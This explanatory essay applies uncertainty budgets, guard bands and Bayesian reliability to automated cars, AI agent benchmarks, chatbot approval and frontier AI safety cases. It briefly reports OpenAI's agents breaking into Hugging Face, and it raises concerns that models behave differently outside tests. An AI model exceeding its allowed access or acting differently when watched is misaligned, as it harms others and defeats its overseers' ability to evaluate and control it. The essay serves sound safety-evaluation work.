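A car may need its camera, brakes and steering and have no backup for any of them. If each fails once in 10,000 trips, the probability that at least one fails on a given trip is almost exactly 3 in 10,000. Adding the squares of the three probabilities and taking the square root would give 1.7 in 10,000, which is too low. That method works for errors in a length because they can have opposite signs and partly cancel, but failures of different parts do not cancel.

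### Weighting failure rates by the conditions of use

A learned model may be very reliable in sunshine and poor in fog, so its overall failure rate depends on how often it meets each condition. Engineers call the frequencies of the different conditions in use the operational profile. If condition i makes up a share wᵢ of use and the failure rate in it is λᵢ, the overall rate is

λ = Σ wᵢλᵢ.

Waymo, for example, uses a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for five cities together. This is an average of the human rates in each city, weighted by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. The rate is 1.95 in Phoenix (34 per cent of Waymo's miles), 2.49 in Los Angeles (25 per cent), 3.25 in Austin (8 per cent), 6.44 in Atlanta (3 per cent) and 6.71 in the San Francisco area (30 per cent). Within each city, Waymo also weights the human rates by how much its cars drive in each area.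 Human drivers who moved from Phoenix to San Francisco would on average have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile without driving any differently.

In 2021, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues published a reliability model that applies the same idea to neural networks that classify images. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate how often the network misclassifies inputs within each cell, and weight each estimate by how often inputs from that cell occur in use. They tried the method on handwritten digits and small photographs. Even a small picture has so many possible variations that nobody can test every cell, so they used a sample of cells around known images.

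The law of propagation works well for such a sum. The sensitivity coefficient for each local failure rate is its weight, and the coefficient for each weight is the local failure rate. The weights are correlated, however, because they must add up to one. Engineers can therefore use the budget to decide whether to test more in fog or measure more precisely how often fog occurs.

The most important row may be an untested condition. Suppose fog makes up 5 per cent of use and the system has passed 1,000 independent tests in it. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate in fog is at most 0.3 per cent, so fog adds at most 0.015 percentage points to the overall rate. If snow makes up 0.1 per cent of use and nobody has tested the system in it, the failure rate in snow could be as high as 100 per cent. Snow could then add up to 0.1 percentage points, more than six times as much as fog. Waymo's comparison covers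 no motorway driving and no appreciable snow.

The "uncertainty wrapper" from Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, estimates the risk for each prediction. It is a separate program that runs around a finished model without altering it, and it distinguishes three sources of uncertainty. The first is model fit, the error that remains under good conditions. The second is input quality, which drops with problems such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. The third is scope, the possibility that someone is using the model where its developers did not intend it to work.

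To estimate the first two, the wrapper sorts test cases with known answers into groups with similar conditions and calculates an upper bound on the error rate in each group. For the third, it estimates the probability that the current input is outside the intended scope, and it assumes that the model is wrong if so. If u is the bound for the group and s the probability of being out of scope, the total is

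1 − (1 − u)(1 − s).

Researchers at the institute tested the approach on pictures of traffic signs with artificial rain, darkness and dirt added. In an invented example, the model recognises all 1,000 signs photographed in clear daylight but misreads 40 of 500 photographed in the dark and rain. The 95 per cent upper bounds on its error rate are then 0.3 per cent and about 10 per cent. If the probability of being out of scope is 1 per cent, the car receives a risk estimate of 1.3 per cent in daylight and about 11 per cent in the dark and rain, and can slow down in the second case. Conformal prediction, however, normally guarantees only an average over all conditions.

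Both methods assume that future inputs resemble the test cases within each cell or group. Engineers can correct for rainier weather by changing the weights, but not for a new design of traffic sign, because that also changes the failure rates within the groups. The scope estimate helps only if the developers thought of a measurement that reveals the change. They can easily detect from GPS that a car is outside its home country, but a new kind of road marking may look like an ordinary one.

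### Prior belief and software updates

Engineers usually know something about a car before its first road test, from simulations, design reviews and tests on closed tracks. Bayes' theorem lets them include this knowledge, but the result can depend on details of the prior distribution that they have no evidence for. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements about the prior and uses the most pessimistic distribution consistent with them. Zhao and others applied the method to road tests of automated cars in 2019.

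In a simple version, the engineers state a probability θ that the death rate is no higher than some low value ε. They want to show that it is no higher than p, the human rate. The most pessimistic prior puts the whole probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where a clean record is the most likely that a bad system could achieve. After m miles without a death, their confidence that the rate is at most p is

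θe^(−εm) / [θe^(−εm) + (1 − θ)e^(−pm)].

The table gives the distance needed to reach 95 per cent confidence if p is RAND's human rate and ε is a tenth of it.

| Prior probability that the car is ten times as safe | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

If the engineers start with even odds, they need slightly more than RAND's 275 million miles. If strong prior evidence makes them 90 per cent confident before the road test, they need 76 million miles, but those miles only raise their confidence to 95 per cent. Most of the final confidence therefore comes from before the test, and if the 90 per cent was a guess, the 95 per cent is not much more reliable.

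A death makes the simple version useless. The engineers said only that the death rate was no higher than ε, which allows a rate of zero. The most pessimistic prior now places the whole probability θ on a rate of zero, and because a death is impossible at that rate, the confidence drops to zero. To avoid this, the engineers have to state a lowest plausible rate too.

After a software update, miles driven on earlier versions may no longer count. Suppose engineers have reached 95 per cent confidence in a claim about a fleet, and they judge that each update has a 5 per cent chance of making the car worse. If these judgements are independent, their confidence falls to 90 per cent after one update and 57 per cent after ten, unless new miles restore it. If they discard the old miles at every update, they may never collect enough for a claim about deaths.

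Waymo pools the miles of all its software and hardware versions because dividing them would reduce statistical power. It argues that studies of other safety technologies also combine versions and even manufacturers, and that recent miles have the most weight because the fleet is growing. But a pooled rate can hide a change in either direction. A worked example on Waymo's page has 34 airbag-deployment crashes in 71.1 million miles. The total of 80 implies only 46 in the next 200 million miles, half the rate per mile. Waymo's software may have improved, or the company may have changed where it drives or how it counts crashes.

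Waymo's latest miles are already informative about serious crashes by themselves. Waymo had recorded three serious crashes by the end of March and still only three by the end of June, after another 50.7 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the rate for that quarter was at most 0.06 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. This result is provisional, because Waymo marks a possibly serious crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. But it shows that a large fleet can provide enough data to judge a new version on serious injuries within months, while judging it on deaths alone would take years.

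### Twelve metrics for AI agents

AI agents have a far smaller operating record than Waymo's cars, and the percentage of tasks they complete is a poor guide to how they fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses twelve metrics to describe reliability separately from average success. The metrics cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, defined as how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the consequences are.

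The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that had no known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers rephrased the instructions, changed data formats, and made the agent's tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent.

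Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on each task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. It measures the same variation within questions as NIST's analysis of benchmarks. Five runs per task are too few to avoid inflating the score. An agent that succeeds half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs never split evenly.

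Reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, although accuracy rose considerably. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Many agents handled tool failures well but did worse on rephrased instructions. Recent models' stated confidence was more realistic, but on GAIA it did not become noticeably better at distinguishing successes from failures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

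These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one set of supporting software, and a language model judged the safety violations. Errors in the full version of τ-bench also affected the metrics, because an agent that confidently gave a right answer could look overconfident when the answer key was wrong.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where a low-severity violation counts 0.25 and a high-severity one counts 1. An agent that makes a severe error in 1 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that makes a minor error in 4 per cent. But wrongly deleting a company's database may do thousands of times as much harm as a minor error, and the scale counts it as only four times as severe. Rabanser and colleagues recognise the general problem and leave safety out of their overall reliability score, so that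 good average results on other measures cannot hide rare disasters. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which the same researchers based on an earlier version of their study with 14 models, recommends that evaluators report the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity as well as the average.

Even a perfect record on these tasks would be weak evidence of safety. Five runs of each of the 26 tasks make 130 trials, so an agent with no severe violations in them could still commit one in up to 2.3 per cent of cases. A company with 10,000 customer requests a day could not rule out 230 severe errors a day. Five runs of the same task are hardly independent, and if they count as one trial, the upper bound rises to about 11 per cent. Aviation, by comparison, aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

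## From an uncertain result to a decision: acceptance limits and AI safety cases

The householder measured an alcove at 902.4 mm but ordered a 901 mm shelf in case the true width was smaller. This kind of margin, between a limit and the values an inspector will accept, is called a guard band. A wider guard band lets fewer bad items through but also rejects more good ones.

JCGM's 2012 guide to checking items against requirements explains how to calculate both risks. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) turns the calculation into standard rules for laboratories. ILAC was the worldwide association of laboratory accreditation bodies until Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over its role on 1 January 2026 (BIPM, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*).

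### Accepting or rejecting a chatbot

Suppose a regulator requires that a chatbot respond harmfully to no more than 10 per cent of a certain type of request. An evaluator measures a rate of 8 per cent, with a standard uncertainty of 1.5 percentage points. These numbers are invented. If the distribution is normal and the evaluator knows nothing else about the chatbot, the probability that it meets the limit is

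p = Φ[(T − y)/u],

where T is the limit, y the measured value and u its standard uncertainty. Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 lies below z. Here z is 2/1.5 = 1.33 and p is 91 per cent, which leaves a 9 per cent chance that the true rate is above the limit.

If the regulator tolerates a chance of only 5 per cent, z must be at least 1.64. The evaluator may then accept only results up to 10 − 1.64 × 1.5 = 7.5 per cent, and must reject this chatbot although it probably meets the limit. The table applies some of ILAC's guard bands to the example. U, the expanded uncertainty with a coverage factor of 2, is 3 points here.

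| Guard band | Highest accepted result | Greatest risk that an accepted chatbot exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None ("simple acceptance") | 10% | 50% |
| 0.83 U | 7.5% | 5% |
| U | 7% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 U | 5.5% | 0.16% |
| 3 U | 1% | under 1 in a million |

The risks in the last column apply to a result exactly at the acceptance limit, and lower results carry less risk. The figures for the widest guard bands depend on the far tails of the normal distribution, and Bailey's survey found that real errors that far out are much more common than the distribution predicts.

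Under simple acceptance, the two parties agree to go by the measured value alone and share the consequences of mistakes. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the UK accreditation body UKAS, explains why this criterion is not a valid decision rule by itself. In the example, simple acceptance would let an evaluator with a standard uncertainty of 5 points accept the same result of 8 per cent, despite a 34 per cent chance that the true value exceeds the limit.

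Inspectors therefore usually limit the uncertainty as well. One rule that JCGM describes for measuring instruments limits U to a third of the permitted error. The chatbot evaluator's uncertainty of 3 points would meet a similar requirement, but it would do so even at a measured rate of 9.9 per cent, where there is a 47 per cent chance that the true rate is too high.

The developer also benefits from a small uncertainty. Under the 5 per cent rule, a chatbot with a true rate of 7.5 per cent fails half the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, the developer must get the true rate down to about 5 per cent, half the legal limit. If the evaluator halved the uncertainty, a true rate of 7.5 per cent would give the same chance.

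### What the uncertainty budget adds

Suppose the 1.5 points combine 1.2 points from the choice of test requests and 0.9 points from the judge model that grades the responses. The developer wants the chatbot to pass and offers to pay for more requests. If the measured rate stays at 8 per cent, the number of requests needed depends on the permitted risk.

| Permitted risk | Standard uncertainty needed | Requests needed |
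|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.22 points | about 2.2 times as many |
| 2.3% | 1.00 points | about 7.6 times as many |
| 1% | 0.86 points | impossible with this judge |

For the last row, the total would have to be smaller than the judge's contribution alone. The developer could pay for people to check the judge's grading, or make the chatbot safer.

JCGM's calculation assumes that the evaluator has corrected all recognised significant systematic effects. Suppose a chatbot scores 7 per cent and passes with a guard band of U, but the judge has missed a fifth of the harmful responses. The best estimate of the true rate is 7/0.8 = 8.75 per cent. The uncertainty grows by the same factor, and the chance that the true rate exceeds the limit is about 25 per cent instead of 2.3 per cent.

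An evaluator can also make a chatbot pass by understating the uncertainty. If the evaluator stated 0.5 points instead of 1.5, the 5 per cent rule would permit results up to 9.2 per cent. The World Anti-Doping Agency avoids this weakness by using the same guard band for all laboratories, whatever uncertainty each one claims. ILAC gives this as one example of how regulators keep the acceptance limit from depending on the laboratory.

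### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

When police enforce a speed limit, they put the guard band on the other side, above the limit. In a JCGM example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and a radar measures speed with a relative standard uncertainty of 2 per cent. To be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver has broken the limit, the police should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more.

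A regulator who wanted to be 95 per cent sure before fining the chatbot's developer would likewise need a measured rate of at least 12.5 per cent. Results between 7.5 and 12.5 per cent are too uncertain to justify either approval or a fine. Under ILAC's four-way rule with a guard band of U, the measured 8 per cent is a "conditional pass", and a result between 10 and 13 per cent would be a "conditional fail".

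JCGM treats the choice of acceptance limit as a business or policy decision. If the costs are known, accepting an item has the lower expected cost when the chance that it is bad, times the cost of accepting a bad one, is less than the chance that it is good, times the cost of rejecting a good one. With a 9 per cent chance that the chatbot exceeds the limit, the regulator should accept it if a wrong acceptance costs less than ten times as much as a wrong rejection. A rule that allows at most a 5 per cent chance implies that a wrong acceptance costs 19 times as much as a wrong rejection.

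ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the decision rule before the measurement, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with another. The customer specifies it because the customer bears the risk. When an AI developer tests its own model against its own threshold, it also chooses the rule, but other people bear much of the risk.

### One model or a hundred resistors

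A manufacturer can accept more doubt about a single item if it knows how its output as a whole varies. JCGM's example is a machine that makes resistors that must have a resistance of 1,500 ± 0.2 ohms. The machine's output has a standard deviation of 0.12 ohms, so about 10% of the resistors are outside the tolerance. An inspector measures each resistor with a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms and accepts those that measure within 0.18 ohms of 1,500.

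| Out of 100 resistors | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Within the tolerance | 83 | 7 |
| Outside the tolerance | 1 | 9 |

The guard band is only a quarter of U, but it reduces the share of bad resistors among those sold from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. It also causes the manufacturer to throw away 7 good ones.

The 1 per cent is an average over all resistors, most of which are well inside the tolerance. A resistor measured exactly at the acceptance limit has about a 16 per cent chance of being out of tolerance, even after the manufacturer combines the reading with what it knows about the machine. JCGM calls the average the global risk and the chance for one item the specific risk.

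Specific risk is more relevant than global risk when an AI developer decides whether to release a model. A developer releases only a few models a year, each built differently from the last, so it has no stable production process from which to calculate a global risk. Even if it did, a low average risk would matter little if the one wrongly accepted model caused a disaster.

### "As a precaution" and "cannot rule out"

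AI developers make such a decision when a new model may have crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards. In February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the higher level, "Critical". Reuters reported that OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

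In both cases OpenAI counted doubt against the model, as an inspector does with a guard band. But neither phrase gives a probability, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI would act on a 1 per cent chance that a model had crossed the threshold or only on a 40 per cent chance. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to nearly every model, since even a chatbot with a measured harmful-response rate of 1 per cent has some chance of a true rate above the 10 per cent limit. OpenAI must be using a narrower meaning, and JCGM's objection to undisclosed safety margins applies here too.

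Putting a number on the margin would be difficult. JCGM's method requires a numerical limit and a single quantity with an essentially unique true value, whereas developers describe dangerous capabilities in words. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites a Google DeepMind definition of a model that can significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats. The word "significantly" leaves a great deal of definitional uncertainty. The paper also points out that such harm requires a person with hostile intentions and the necessary resources, so it does not depend on the model alone.

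A developer could use a benchmark score as a substitute for the risk of an attack and set a limit on the score with a guard band. The guard band would cover the uncertainty in the score, but the developer would still have to justify inferring the risk from the score.

### Safety cases and the handling of doubts

Engineers in several industries set out such reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Habli and colleagues, the UK nuclear industry first adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators set goals and left operators to show how they met them. The offshore oil and rail industries followed after fatal accidents in the late 1980s.

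Safety cases have a mixed reputation. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft warned that a safety case can degenerate into paperwork. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that industries have adopted them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox et al., 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to the claim that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer first builds a positive case, in which evidence supports simple claims that together imply the main one. Critics then look for "defeaters", specific reasons for doubt. The developer must refute each one, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or list it as a residual doubt. Finally, the developer judges whether the residual doubts are small enough to release the system.

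One claim in their hypothetical case is that, if someone uses the model for a new type of cyberattack, the company will detect the attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim depends on three others, about incident monitoring, revision of the safety case and an emergency shutdown procedure. It also depends on a side-claim, which is easy to forget to write down, that the company performs the three steps one after another without delay.

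The evidence for the last step is a successful test of the shutdown procedure. One example of a defeater that Barrett and colleagues give is evidence that staff will not follow the procedure under pressure. This would not change the test result, but it would cast doubt on whether the test represents real conditions. Other defeaters contradict a claim directly or cast doubt on the quality of the evidence.

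Assurance 2.0 also assesses how much the evidence has changed confidence in a claim. If engineers gave a claim a 90 per cent probability before a test and 95 per cent after it, the test added 5 percentage points, and most of their confidence came from elsewhere. Their confidence before the test plays the same role as the prior belief in an automated car's safety did in the road-miles calculation.

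A second piece of evidence adds most when it differs from the first. Suppose a claim about a model has a probability of 80 per cent after one test. Passing a near-copy of that test, which the model would always pass if the claim were true and 90 per cent of the time if it were false, raises the probability only to 82 per cent. Passing a different test, which the model would pass 95 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 30 per cent if it were false, raises it to 93 per cent.

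### Multiplying probabilities through an argument

Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of the cyber case with seven components, all of which had to hold. They calculated that an overall confidence of 95 per cent required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply, and 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. A more cautious method adds the doubts, and seven doubts of 0.7 per cent total about 5 per cent, which again leaves about 95 per cent.

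Combining the doubts about the premises by root-sum-square would give only 1.9 per cent. That figure is too low because false premises don't cancel each other out, just as failures of a car's parts don't.

The more components an argument has, the more confidence each one needs to reach the same overall confidence. With a hundred independent components at 99.3 per cent each, overall confidence would be only about 50 per cent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach even 99.3 per cent for claims about uncertain future events.

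They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim could help. If two independent arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent. As with the two systems for detecting pedestrians, the true chance would be higher if both arguments could fail for the same reason, such as a misleading benchmark.

Many specialists distrust such numbers. A review by Graydon and Holloway, cited by Barrett and colleagues, found that some methods can give implausible results and that their advocates usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them. Of 19 practitioners in an interview study, 13 viewed numerical confidence negatively and only one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, reply that their method is conservative and applies only to arguments whose logic has already been checked and found sound. But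 even they attach little meaning to the final percentage, which they use to compare versions of an argument or to find the part that most needs work.

The gauge-block laboratory could use its budget in the same way. But it could also defend its total, because a certificate and repeated readings supported most of it. In a safety case, many of the starting probabilities are opinions.

Barrett and colleagues propose getting these probabilities from a panel of language models, which replace the experts in the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert estimates. They value the procedure because others can reproduce it. However, the models may share a bias, as judge models can, and reproducing their estimates would not reveal it.

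A developer can also raise confidence by claiming less. In the chatbot example, the same evidence supports a rate below 10 per cent with 91 per cent confidence and a rate below 12 per cent with 99.6 per cent confidence. Barrett and colleagues likewise distinguish the strength of a safety claim from the confidence in it. A reader who sees only "99.6 per cent confidence" needs to know which claim it refers to.

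### Where an uncertainty budget fits in the argument

An uncertainty budget is most useful for the claims at the bottom of a safety case that rest on measurements. In the seven-day claim, for example, suppose drills give average times of 0.8 days for detection, 3.5 days for revising the safety case and 0.5 days for the shutdown, with standard deviations for a single incident of 0.3, 1.0 and 0.2 days. The average total is 4.8 days. If the three times vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 1.0² + 0.2²) = 1.06 days. If it is also normally distributed, it has a 2 per cent chance of exceeding seven days.

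If a serious attack slows all three steps together, the standard deviations add directly to 1.5 days and the chance rises to 7 per cent. Real delays probably have a longer tail than a normal distribution, so both figures may be too low. The company can still use the calculation to see which step to speed up and why it should rehearse all three together.

| Part of the argument | What a budget can contribute |
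|---|---|
| A measured rate or time stays within a limit | The probability that it does, and the largest source of doubt |
| Several measured times add up to less than a limit | A combined uncertainty, including correlations |
| Tests represent real conditions | A component for the difference, if someone has measured it, for instance in unannounced drills |
| Past attacks are a guide to AI-enabled ones | Little, because there are no observations of the new kind |
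| The claims together imply the conclusion | Nothing, because this is a question of logic |

In the fourth row, the conclusion of Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical case is that a new type of attack enabled by AI will not cause more than a billion dollars of damage within seven days of detection, because no earlier new type of attack did. An engineer could calculate a precise interval for the damage from past attacks, but it would not show whether those attacks are a fair comparison for an AI-enabled one.

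### Access, evidence and independence

Industries such as car making have standards that specify how much safety work a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found none for frontier AI, so developers have to decide for themselves when they have done enough.

NIST has begun with the narrower problem of how to choose automated benchmarks, run them and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced voluntary draft guidelines on this, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST acknowledges that such benchmarks cannot serve every purpose of an evaluation. The guidelines complement its statistical report on benchmark and generalized accuracy.

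In September 2026, executives of six AI and chip companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports doubts about how much such evaluators can learn. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that moving from a single model to a system of several agents adds many more sources of variance.

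Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees. Outside tests have often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses an earlier version internally. Apollo's example is the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo has an interest in the outcome, since it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Still, its argument is consistent with METR's view that pre-release tests alone cannot show whether a model behaves differently in ordinary use.

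Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns that access alone is not evidence and discusses how to make sure its results are useful. Similarly, a laboratory inspector who is allowed into the room still has to read the thermometers, compare them with a reference and know what deviation is acceptable. An embedded evaluator could compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use, replacing a guess about the difference with a measured correction. The evaluator and the company would still have to agree beforehand on which result should stop a release.

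Evaluators also need to be free to report a bad result. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has issued AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the conditions for overlooking evaluators' recent employment and pending job offers at the companies they assess. He also argues that the conditions cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage, because evaluators may fear that they will not be invited back after a critical report. If so, hiring three evaluators instead of one would not help much, because all three would have the same reason to be lenient.
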